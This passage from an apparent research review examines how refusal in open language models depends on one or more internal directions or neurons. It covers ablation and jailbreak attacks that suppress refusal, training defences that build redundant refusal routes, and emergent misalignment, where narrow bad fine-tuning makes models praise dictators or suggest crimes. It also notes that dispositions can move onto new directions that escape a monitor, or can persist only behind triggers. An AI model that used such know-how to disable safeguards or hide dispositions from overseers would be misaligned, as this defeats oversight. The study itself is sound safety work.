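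The experiments on refusal did not vary an upstream signal gradually, so they can't show whether refusal components follow the rule Ahmad and colleagues propose. But some components seem to oppose refusal. In Siu and colleagues' models, attention provided most of the signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, while the outputs of some MLPs opposed the refusal direction. Wei and colleagues slightly improved resistance to jailbreaks by deleting the parts of Llama 2 that mattered least for refusal. In models that reason before they answer, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies heads that suppress refusal, and switching off a small share of them reduced harmful outputs to below 10 percent.

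If the components that oppose refusal do so less when the refusal signal weakens, they would make the parts that promote refusal look less important in an ablation. Components that oppose refusal by a fixed amount would not have this effect. Researchers could tell the two apart by reducing the refusal signal in steps and measuring the opposing components at each step.

A common way of scoring safety heads also has trouble with backups. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a score that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, which measures how much the probability of refusal falls when researchers remove one head:

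score = average of max(0, P(refusal) − P(refusal without the head)).

If either of two heads is enough to make a model refuse, each scores zero when removed alone. The maximum in the formula also gives zero to any head that suppresses refusal. Zhou and colleagues build larger sets by repeatedly adding the head that increases the combined score most, but neither of the two redundant heads would increase it at the first step. Methods that start by removing one component at a time are therefore likely to find the parts of a value that have no backup and miss the rest.

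## Evidence from training models to refuse by several independent routes

Researchers can try to create backup refusal mechanisms instead of looking for existing ones. They switch off part of a model's refusal mechanism and train the model to refuse anyway, which should push it to develop another. This is the most direct test of whether redundancy makes refusal more robust, because researchers can train a second model the same way with nothing switched off, then attack both and compare the results.

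Most of these studies report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. The rate depends on which requests are used and how the answers are judged. Removing the refusal direction from the same Llama 3 model gave a rate of 53.3 percent in one study and 92.5 percent in another, so rates can be compared only within a study.

### Training with one direction removed

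Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that four kinds of jailbreak prompt all shifted the activations of three open models roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the activation along this direction to its usual level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Removing the direction during training could therefore simulate many kinds of attack at once.

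The ReFAT method trains a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones helpfully. For some of the harmful requests, it also removes the refusal direction from the activations, so the model has to recognise harm by other means. Because training changes the activations, ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

With the direction removed, attacks on the original Llama 3 8B succeeded 53.3 percent of the time. They succeeded 50.8 percent of the time after ordinary refusal training and 10.4 percent after ReFAT on the same requests. ReFAT also cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 29.9 to 11.5 percent, while ordinary refusal training hardly changed it. Some of the jailbreaks that still worked made the model reply in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied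 requests.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, DeepRefusal. It computes one refusal direction before training, then removes it at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. It also trains the model to switch to a refusal after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. In Llama 3 8B, the success rate of attacks that remove the direction fell from 92.5 to 0.2 percent.

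After training, removing the original refusal direction from Llama 2 7B no longer worked at all as an attack. But when the researchers computed a new refusal direction from the trained model and removed it, the attack success rate was 36.9 percent. Training seems to have moved many of the model's refusals to a new direction instead of adding a second one, which would leave the model about as dependent on a single direction as before.

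ReFAT updates the refusal direction during training. When Xie and colleagues tried this with DeepRefusal on Llama 3 8B, attacks that removed the direction after training still succeeded 75.8 percent of the time. They found that the updated directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal.

### Removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, designed a method that stops a model from falling back on directions it used earlier. The name comes from engineering, where an electric lock is fail-open if it opens in a power cut and fail-closed if it stays shut. Coalson and Hong call ordinary refusal fail-open because a model that loses one direction starts to answer harmful requests.

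Each round of their training has three steps:

1. Search by gradient descent for a direction r_k that stops refusal when removed and causes it when added. This is the search method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Remove r_k and all earlier directions from the activations, at every layer and token, whenever the model reads a harmful request.
3. Train the model to refuse under these conditions, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

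They repeat this for ten rounds. The removal in the second step is

h′ = h − Q Qᵀ h,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span r₁ to r_k. With only one direction, this is ordinary ablation by projection.

The third step minimises

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t; r₁ … r_k removed) + λ Σ KL(p_original ‖ p_new).

The first sum runs over the tokens y_t of a refusal to a harmful request x. It is small when the model, with the directions removed, gives each of those tokens a high probability. The second sum covers harmless requests, with nothing removed. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new model predicts the next token exactly as the original did and grows as their predictions diverge. The researchers set λ, the relative weight of the second sum, to 1.

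They trained the models on 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, with answers that the original model had written. The harmless requests included 200 that only sound dangerous. Of the ten versions of each model, they kept the one that best resisted attacks on 50 separate harmful requests.

The average attack success rate across five models and six kinds of jailbreak prompt was 1.6 percent, compared with about 28 percent for the original models. Four other training defences averaged between 2.1 and 11.1 percent, including DeepRefusal at 3.3 percent.

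### The same training without the accumulation

Ten rounds of refusal training might lower the attack success rate even without redundancy. To check this, Coalson and Hong trained a second version of Llama 3 8B using the same procedure, requests and loss, but removed only the latest direction in each round. This version could therefore reuse directions from earlier rounds.

Both versions have several directions that affect refusal. In each, the researchers added the ten directions one at a time, and five of them made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests.

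The two versions differed when the researchers removed the directions cumulatively. With all ten removed, the attack success rate rose from 0 to only 1 percent in the main version, but from 0 to 97 percent in the version trained with one direction removed per round. Extra training can't explain this gap, because both models had the same amount. The models differed in whether they could keep using their old directions while learning new ones.

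In a similar comparison on Gemma 2 2B, the version with all earlier directions removed was about one-fifth as vulnerable to the four strongest kinds of jailbreak prompt as the version with one removed per round. The two versions were within about 3 percentage points of each other on general accuracy and on the share of harmless requests they answered. This is the best evidence so far that redundancy causes robustness to jailbreak prompts, though it comes from one small model.

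However, the 1 percent figure mainly confirms that the tenth round of training also works on new requests, because that round trains the model to refuse with exactly those ten directions removed. The remaining refusals presumably come from something the model learned in that round. The test shows that this unidentified mechanism works without the ten directions, but it doesn't show that the directions would be enough to produce refusals if the mechanism were removed.

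Another experiment comes closer to testing the reverse. Coalson and Hong searched the finished models for one new direction and removed only that. In Llama 3 8B this produced harmful answers to 17 percent of requests, down from 93 percent in the original model but far more than removing all ten old directions did. The older directions therefore did not maintain refusal for those requests. In three other models the figure was between 0 and 1.5 percent. Coalson and Hong did not remove a second and third new direction together, as an attacker with access to the weights could.

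### What jailbreak prompts do to the new directions

One comparison shows directly how depending on a single direction makes a model vulnerable. One kind of jailbreak still succeeded 82 percent of the time against a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to switch to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. The jailbreak cut activation along the refusal direction by 96.4 percent. When Coalson and Hong restored that activation while the model was answering, the jailbreak never succeeded. When they instead added a random vector of the same size, it still succeeded 80 percent of the time.

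In their own version of Llama 3 8B, no jailbreak suppressed all the refusal directions so thoroughly. Five directions were clearly more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. One kind of jailbreak weakened all five by 10 to 15 percent. Two others weakened the first two by 53 to 58 percent and the other three by 25 to 45 percent.

Coalson and Hong conclude that some directions always remain active enough to enforce refusal. But each of these jailbreaks weakened all five directions at once, as a shared cause would. Because the directions don't fail independently, multiplying their failure rates would make the model look far safer than it is.

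The other five directions, from rounds six to ten, were almost inactive on every kind of prompt, so ten rounds of training did not produce ten identifiable working routes. The researchers suggest that the later rounds taught the model to refuse by non-linear means that a search for directions can't detect.

Llama 3 8B also has a weakness that removing directions did not reveal. If an attacker can write the first few words of the model's answer, so that it seems to have agreed already, the trained model goes on to give a harmful answer 83.5 to 87.5 percent of the time. All of its routes apparently depend on refusing at the start, which makes this a common-cause failure. In Xie and colleagues' tests, DeepRefusal, which trains on answers that begin badly, reduced the success rate of such attacks on the same model to 0.4 percent. The attacks succeeded at most 5.5 percent of the time on three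 of Coalson and Hong's other models, even without that training.

The trained models did better against attackers who keep trying. An automated attack that made 1,200 random variations of each harmful request succeeded on 8.4 percent of requests to the trained Llama 2 7B. With 7,200 variations, it succeeded on 14 percent, compared with 98 percent for the original model. If every request had been equally vulnerable on every attempt, the rate would have risen to about 41 percent, so most of the requests on which early attempts failed seem to be much harder to attack successfully.

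### A rival method without separate routes

*Latent adversarial training* achieves almost the same robustness without trying to build separate routes. During training, it searches for changes to the activations that would make the model answer harmfully, then trains the model to refuse despite them. In Coalson and Hong's comparison, its average attack success rate was 2.1 percent, 0.44 percentage points higher than their method's. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), and latent adversarial training did better on two of the five models.

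On one of those two, Gemma 2 9B, a single kind of jailbreak accounted for most of the shortfall. It succeeded 21.5 percent of the time against Coalson and Hong's version, but never against the versions with latent adversarial training or DeepRefusal.

Resisting jailbreak prompts does not seem to require much redundancy. After latent adversarial training, only 2 percent of jailbreaks worked on Llama 3 8B, but removing its difference-of-means direction made it answer 51.5 percent of harmful requests. The corresponding figures for Gemma 2 2B were 3.3 and 56.5 percent. Both models still depend heavily on one direction, but prompts rarely suppress it. Making one route hard to disturb may protect a model from prompts about as well as adding more routes does, though it protects much less against someone who can edit the activations.

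### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Training models to withstand the loss of directions also gives them some protection against the loss of neurons. Coalson and Hong used Wei and colleagues' method to choose safety neurons, then deleted them from four of their trained models and from the originals. Three of the originals reached attack success rates of at least 85 percent while losing less than 8 percent in general accuracy. The trained models typically lost about 19 percent in accuracy before reaching similar attack success rates.

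Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, train against the loss of neurons directly, while a developer is fine-tuning a model for some other task. Every 200 steps, they train a linear probe for harmful requests at each layer, and select the 5 percent of neurons to which it gives the largest positive weights. The safety part of the loss is

L = L_on + L_off + KL(p_off ‖ p_on),

where L_on is low when the model refuses harmful requests normally, L_off is low when it refuses them with the selected neurons set to zero, and the last term keeps its predictions similar in the two conditions. Improving safety sometimes conflicts with improving the task. In that case, the method picks one of the two gradients at random and subtracts the part that opposes the other.

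A published attack that finds and disables safety neurons succeeded 89 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B after ordinary fine-tuning, and 4 percent of the time after training with NeuronGuard. When Gao and colleagues selected the neurons only once, before training, the attack succeeded 29 percent of the time. A fixed list of neurons seems to go out of date as the model comes to rely on others.

They also prove a guarantee, but it assumes a kind of attack that has little to do with redundancy. Suppose a layer has s safety neurons, and an attacker can exploit each one independently with probability α. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

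P = 1 − (1 − α)^s.

If the defence covers a fraction ρ of these neurons and the attacker can use only the rest, the exponent becomes (1 − ρ)s. With 100 neurons, α = 1 percent and 80 percent coverage, P falls from 63 to 18 percent. Under the theorem, the upper bound on attack success also falls if the KL term is no more than half the square of the fall in P. That limit is about 0.10 in this example.

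The formula counts the exploitation of any one neuron as a breach. With three neurons and α of 10 percent, P is 27.1 percent. It would be the same for three refusal routes that must all work, but only 0.1 percent for three routes that can each refuse alone. Under this formula, spreading safety over more neurons would make a model less safe. The guaranteed improvement comes from assuming that an attacker cannot reach the covered neurons, although the method switches them off only during training. A lower upper bound also does not guarantee a lower attack success rate. The experiments are much better evidence for NeuronGuard than the theorem is.

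Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, show more clearly how much the removal itself contributes. They find safety neurons by comparing activations on pairs of very similar harmful and harmless requests. They then train the model on 1,000 examples of preferring safe answers to harmful ones, along with some harmless requests. During training they switch off the safety neurons, most important first, until all the ones they originally identified are off. After training they switch them all back on, so the model should have both its old mechanism and whatever it learned to use in its place.

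To test the trained model, they searched it again for safety neurons and removed the ones they found. The table shows how harmful Gemma 2 2B's answers were after this attack, from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a detailed harmful answer).

| Training before the attack | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Preference training with no neurons removed | 0.52 |
| The same, with random neurons removed | 0.50 |
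| The same, with all safety neurons removed at the start | 0.38 |
| The same, with safety neurons removed gradually | 0.23 |

Preference training alone accounts for 0.19 of the total improvement of 0.48, or about two fifths. Most of the rest depends on removing the neurons that the model was using to refuse. Removing random neurons instead adds almost nothing, so the method does more than make the model tolerate damage in general.

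The training also protects against other kinds of attack. When the researchers removed the refusal direction, harmfulness was 0.80 in the original Gemma 2 2B and 0.08 in the trained version. The improvement was smaller in Llama 3.2 3B, where harmfulness fell from 0.57 to 0.30. The researchers also tripled the number of rounds in the neuron attack, removing about 15 percent of the neurons it targets. This raised harmfulness only to between 0.25 and 0.39 in the four models they tested.

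Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not need to update their list of neurons during training, whereas Gao and colleagues found updating important. The results may differ because Dashtbani and Dmitrienko keep every removed neuron switched off, as Coalson and Hong do with directions, while NeuronGuard replaces its old list with a new one. But the studies also used different attacks and mostly different models, which could explain the difference too. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they did not directly measure how widely refusal is spread across the trained models' neurons. They infer this from how well the models resist attack.

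### Varying the refusals or hiding the direction

Refusal might be concentrated because refusals are so repetitive. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that the training signal from the first token of each refusal explains much of the resulting refusal direction in a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. If nearly every refusal starts with the same words, the training updates all push the activations in nearly the same way.

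Labunets measured the spread of these changes with the *stable rank*. Suppose the changes have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on along perpendicular directions, with σ₁ the largest. The stable rank is then

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, while three equal strengths give 3. Training on refusals with varied openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to remove. This defence would be very easy to apply because it changes only the training examples. But a model that spreads refusal over three directions may need all three to refuse, so a higher stable rank does not by itself mean that the model could still refuse if one were removed.

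Making a refusal direction harder to find can also protect it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits a model's weights without retraining. The edited weights write a small random vector, called an alias, to the residual stream in place of the refusal signal. Truong then adjusts the later layers to respond to the alias roughly as they did to the original signal. An attacker who computes the difference of means should get a less useful direction.

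The edit conceals the existing refusal mechanism without adding a second one, so it does not create redundancy. It also gives no protection against an attacker who has a copy of the unedited weights. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the computed direction lowered a refusal score from 7.1 to −16.0 in the original model and from 7.2 to −1.3 in the edited one, so the attack still considerably weakens refusal. The edit also cut the model's score on a school mathematics test from 0.56 to 0.34. In Llama 3 8B, the mathematics score fell only from 0.70 to 0.69, but the edit added little protection.

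### What the added robustness costs

The main expected drawback is more refusals of harmless requests, since each additional route can trigger a refusal by mistake. Researchers usually test for this with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python program. The table shows Coalson and Hong's results in percent, including those for a sixth model they tested separately.

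| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Borderline prompts answered before | Borderline prompts answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2 | 1.0 | 72 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 | 0.5 | 98 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 | 1.1 | 98 | 88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 | 4.6 | 100 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5 | 1.1 | 94 | 96 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 46.0 | 1.9 | 94 | 100 |

The test had only 50 borderline prompts, so each one counts for 2 percentage points and small differences mean little. The falls for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B are too large to be explained by the small sample, but redundancy may not have caused them. Llama 2 7B answered 10 percent of the borderline prompts after latent adversarial training, and 30 percent after a form of refusal training that removes no directions. On ordinary and borderline requests together, Coalson and Hong's five main models answered 88.5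 percent on average, against 77.6 percent for latent adversarial training. Their method also needs about two forward and two backward passes through the network for each update, while latent adversarial training needs eleven.

DeepRefusal more cleanly isolates the downsides of removing the refusal direction. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B several times on the same kinds of examples, changing only the probability of removal.

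| Probability of removal in training | Attack success when the direction is removed | Harmless borderline prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Nearly all of the protection comes from raising the removal rate from 0.3 to 0.5, while refusals of harmless prompts rise with every increase in the rate. At lower rates, the model can apparently do well enough in training by relying on the direction whenever it is still present. Removing the direction more than half the time adds very little protection on this test and makes the model refuse far more harmless prompts.

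Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report far fewer needless refusals, with their four models refusing only 1 to 4 percent of borderline prompts. However, they trained on 150 prompts from the same collection of 250 and tested on the other 100. Coalson and Hong likewise trained on 200 borderline prompts from that collection. Models trained with either method might refuse more often when a harmless request sounds dangerous in an unfamiliar way. NeuronGuard's main results cover attack success and accuracy on the task the developer is training for, neither of which would show an increase in needless refusals.

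### Small models and a single behaviour

These experiments all used open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larger models may store refusal differently to begin with. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction stops refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models but is not enough in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Size can't fully explain this, because Arditi and colleagues greatly reduced refusal in a model with 72 billion parameters by removing one direction. The Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. Coalson and Hong did not test such models, and they warn that their method may not apply directly because these models may refuse by non-linear means.

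The attackers in these studies can rewrite prompts, edit activations or delete neurons. Xie et al. and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude attackers who retrain the model on harmful examples, although anyone who downloads an open model can do this.

The methods build backups only for refusing harmful requests, and the little evidence about other values is ambiguous. After training with Addition by Subtraction, four models scored 9 to 14 percentage points higher on TruthfulQA, the usual test of honesty. The improvement may have come from spreading out refusal or from the preference examples alone. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko do not report the TruthfulQA score of the version trained on the same preferences with no neurons removed, which would help distinguish the two explanations. To build redundancy for honesty, researchers would first need to find a direction or a set of neurons whose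 removal makes a model lie. They would then need training examples in which the model tells the truth without them.

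## Evidence from fine-tuning: how values change together and return after removal

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If two values share part of a network, fine-tuning that changes one should often change the other. Fine-tuning can also show whether a removed tendency returns. Beyond refusal, these experiments test whether a model recommends crimes, deceives people or talks about controlling them.

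### Insecure code and praise for dictators

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and suggested crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow bad training leads to broad bad behaviour like this. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions, at 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a wider set of 48.

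Fine-tuning a model on insecure code also changed its respect for the law and for other people's freedom, so these values probably depend on something in common. If the network stored each value separately, the training should have affected only how it writes code. In a second experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned less from the code itself than from what it implied about whoever wrote it, which is a clue to what the values depend on.

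But not every value changes. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), these models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Refusal must therefore be partly separate from whatever changed, so a test that measures only refusal could miss the change.

### Features that resemble characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on those subjects did not cause it. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the bad advice does more than weaken trained refusals.

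The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside the model. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training, steered along each one, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

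Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many *personas*, or characters it can imitate, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give such advice, so the model also shows their other traits.

The misalignment involved several features. Many of the ten concern sarcasm, and their directions are related but not identical. Steering along the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering along a satire feature did produce factual errors. Different sets of bad advice activated different mixtures of features. Steering along one feature at a time can't show whether the other features could sustain the misalignment without that one.

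OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes the features whose activity fell most. The feature with the largest drop is very active at the start of every assistant reply, and strengthening it brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. Weakening such features in the original model often had little effect, whereas the toxic persona feature had an effect both when strengthened and when weakened. OpenAI concludes that some features drive misalignment and others protect against it. A protective feature, like a dormant backup head, may seem useless to a researcher who removes it from a well-behaved model, because nothing is pushing that model towards misalignment.

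Separately trained models seem to change in much the same way. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found that they converge on nearly the same direction. Nadaf tested this on three published models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After subtracting the changes common to any fine-tuning, Nadaf measured a similarity of 0.90 among the three models' changes, compared with 0.11 for random changes of matched size.

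### A structure that exists before the bad training

Soligo and colleagues measured models that were already misaligned, so the bad training could have created the direction. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. The model read the same answer twice, once after a description of the answer's author as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the author as careful. Because the answer was the same, any difference in its activations came from the description.

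From many such differences, Nadaf extracted the four strongest directions for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sports and code. Four perpendicular directions and all their mixtures form a four-dimensional *subspace*. The overlap between two of these subspaces is

overlap = (sum of (uᵢ · vⱼ)² over all pairs) / 4,

where the u's and v's are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span each subspace. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 4/5,120, or 0.00078, for random ones in this model's residual stream. The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, or 657 times the random level.

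That ratio is less remarkable than it sounds, because writing style gave a high one too. When Nadaf repeated the procedure with descriptions of style instead of character, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped at 0.801, about a thousand times the random level. A better test is to compare the part of the character subspaces shared by all four subjects with the corresponding part for style. About 82 percent of the shared character part lay outside the shared style part, so it seems to be mostly something other than style.

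Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that already had instruction training, so the result doesn't show whether the structure came from that training or existed before it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations from a model without instruction training could help predict which questions would get misaligned answers after narrow fine-tuning. This hints that some of the structure existed before instruction training.

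### Learning what kind of author is speaking

Nadaf compares two explanations for why the bad behaviour spreads. On the *inference* account, the model treats the training examples as evidence about their author and revises its picture of that author on every subject. On the *accumulation* account, training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour.

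A calculation shows how the inference account works. Suppose a model initially gives a 1 percent probability that the author is reckless. A reckless author gives bad advice half the time, and a careful author does so 1 percent of the time. Each bad answer multiplies the odds of recklessness by 50, so the probability rises to 34 percent after one bad answer and 96 percent after two. If the answers are for a security course, a careful author would be as likely to write them as a reckless one, and the probability stays at 1 percent.

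Nadaf's evidence for this account is mixed. Misaligned answers were more likely after the first training step on insecure code than after the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. But the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect the two steps shared, and a step on harmless chat data had a stronger effect than either. After full training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the educational version. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o therefore did not appear in this model's behaviour.

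### Blocking and injecting the subspace

The strongest evidence comes from two interventions on the subspace. Nadaf projected the subspace out of the residual stream throughout fine-tuning on bad advice and separately injected it into the original model.

| Treatment | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Bad fine-tuning with a random subspace blocked | 27.5% |
| Bad fine-tuning with the persona subspace blocked | 0.0% |
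| No fine-tuning, persona subspace injected at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Injecting a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment. At the strongest setting in the table, at least 98 percent of the answers were still coherent. The subspace also overlaps with the direction for the model's usual assistant character, so the block might have worked by disturbing that character. Nadaf ruled this out by removing the overlap and repeating the experiment, which again produced no misaligned answers.

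The main problem is that the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson. On a scale where 1 means the model always gives the kind of bad advice it was trained on, its score fell from 0.902 to 0. The experiment can't show whether the block removed something specific to misalignment or left the model unable to play any bad character, including the bad adviser in the training examples. The random subspace was also an imperfect comparison because, despite having the same number of dimensions, it may have carried much less of the model's normal activity.

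Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only 36 percent (margin of error 17 to 52 percent). A model may therefore need the subspace to acquire the disposition but not to keep most of it, perhaps because other routes sustain what remains. However, the late projection may also have been a weaker intervention.

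All of this evidence comes from one 14-billion-parameter model and one fine-tuning method, which trains small additions to the weights. Nadaf cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in which emergent misalignment mostly did not appear in open models, so even the basic effect may depend on the model and the training method.

### Edits to the weights afterwards

A developer who discovers a bad disposition after training might try to edit it out of the weights. Nadaf tried three ways of doing this, and all three failed.

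One edit was meant to remove the lasting disposition while keeping the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, but it weakened the ability at least as much as the disposition. Another edit subtracted the persona directions from the weight changes from fine-tuning. Those directions accounted for only 0.3 percent of the changes, and removing them did not reduce misalignment.

The last edit tried to stop the network from writing into the persona subspace, much as researchers edit a model's weights to remove a refusal direction. When Nadaf then injected the persona signal by hand, it had as strong an effect as in the unedited model. This is unsurprising, because even if an edit stops the network from writing a signal, later layers may still respond to it. More surprisingly, when Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97 percent of it lay inside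 the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

Retraining did not cause the subspace to return, so the edit must have left the network some way to write to it. Nadaf found that fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a different set of weight directions, but did not try editing those after training. An edit aimed at them might therefore succeed. The tests of these edits also measured the probability the model assigned to prepared answers, not how it behaved when writing its own.

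Blocking weight changes during training worked no better when Nadaf targeted the persona subspace. Misalignment was 26.6 percent with this block and 26.7 percent without it. The same subspace mattered a great deal in the activations but hardly at all in the weights, which shows that the place where researchers can change a behaviour can differ from the place where they can edit it permanently.

Nadaf reports that Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised the features linked to misalignment during training, but the misalignment returned when the model went through the training data a second time. When Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) penalised a direction for an unwanted trait, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Coalson and Hong used this tendency to make a model learn new refusal directions by blocking the existing ones.

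### Characters that become harder to tell apart

Nadaf assumes that fine-tuning selects a character the model can already represent. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

Models from four families played 100 different people and answered a questionnaire about morality with ratings from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times as each person. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its answers, which rose to 73 percent after training on insecure code and 48 percent after training on secure code. The models' scores for consistency when repeating a question as the same person also fell, by an average of 75 percent after insecure code and 60 percent after secure code, so most of the lost consistency came from fine-tuning in general.

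The models still did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task with the same answer format. General damage therefore does not explain the changes.

For one model, Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente also recorded the activations produced by 1,000 descriptions of people. They estimated how many directions the differences between people occupied with the *participation ratio*,

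PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. Ten directions with equal variation give a ratio of 10, while variation almost entirely along one direction gives a ratio near 1. The ratio was lower after training on insecure code than in the original model or after training on secure code, most clearly in the last layers. They had only one training run of each kind, so chance differences between runs could explain some of this.

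This damage can't be the whole cause of misalignment. Nadaf, and separately Wang and colleagues, produced misaligned answers by steering models that had not undergone the bad training, and whose ability to represent characters was presumably intact. The two accounts are compatible, as Costa and Vicente acknowledge, because fine-tuning could strengthen a bad character while blurring the differences between characters. Through such blurring, a model could lose a value without losing any particular component, if the value belonged to a character the model no longer represents distinctly.

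### Many changes and a few causes

Fine-tuning can change far more features than a shared subspace with a handful of dimensions might suggest. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four open models from three families on medical, legal or security advice changed the average activity of 7 to 27 percent of their sparse autoencoder features. At least 9,000 features changed in each model, though a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change.

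These percentages include changes caused by good advice as well as bad, so they overstate how much of the network is involved in misalignment. Most of the 200 features with the largest changes in activity had no obvious connection to misalignment and responded to things like the structure of a conversation. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

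The size of a feature's change did not predict its effect on behaviour. Vetter and colleagues picked 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and steering along 25 of them made a well-behaved model misaligned. Steering along randomly chosen features almost never did. Steering along the strongest single feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after bad fine-tuning.

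A feature that can cause misalignment may not be the one causing it in a given model. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the feature that most strongly induced misalignment in an aligned model did not reliably reduce misalignment in a misaligned one. Adjusting other features worked much better. In a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on bad medical data, strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5 to 1.25 percent. Bad fine-tuning can apparently produce similar behaviour through several mechanisms, and researchers have to find the one that a particular model uses.

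Nadaf's subspace captures what a model needs in order to become misaligned, while the thousands of changed features cover everything that changes along the way. Both describe the same kind of event on different scales, and neither shows that a model stores all its values in one place. Emergent misalignment does show that a model can link things that people keep separate, as with the confusion of moral and grammatical goodness in Qwen2.5.

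### When the persistent disposition is a bad one

The training methods that make refusal robust would work equally well on an unwanted disposition. Suppose a chatbot has learned to flatter users through three mechanisms, each of which is enough on its own. If a developer removes one, the chatbot will still flatter. If training pressure moves the flattery onto new directions, a monitor that measures only the old direction will no longer detect it, even though it remains.

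Some attempts to remove a bad disposition make it worse or hide it. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a model away from the persona direction during bad fine-tuning, instead of projecting the direction out, and misaligned answers rose from 24 to 51 percent. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the steering because it pushed the activations below zero. *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that common remedies can leave a model misaligned only on prompts that contain some trigger. A low rate of bad answers on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that the disposition is gone.

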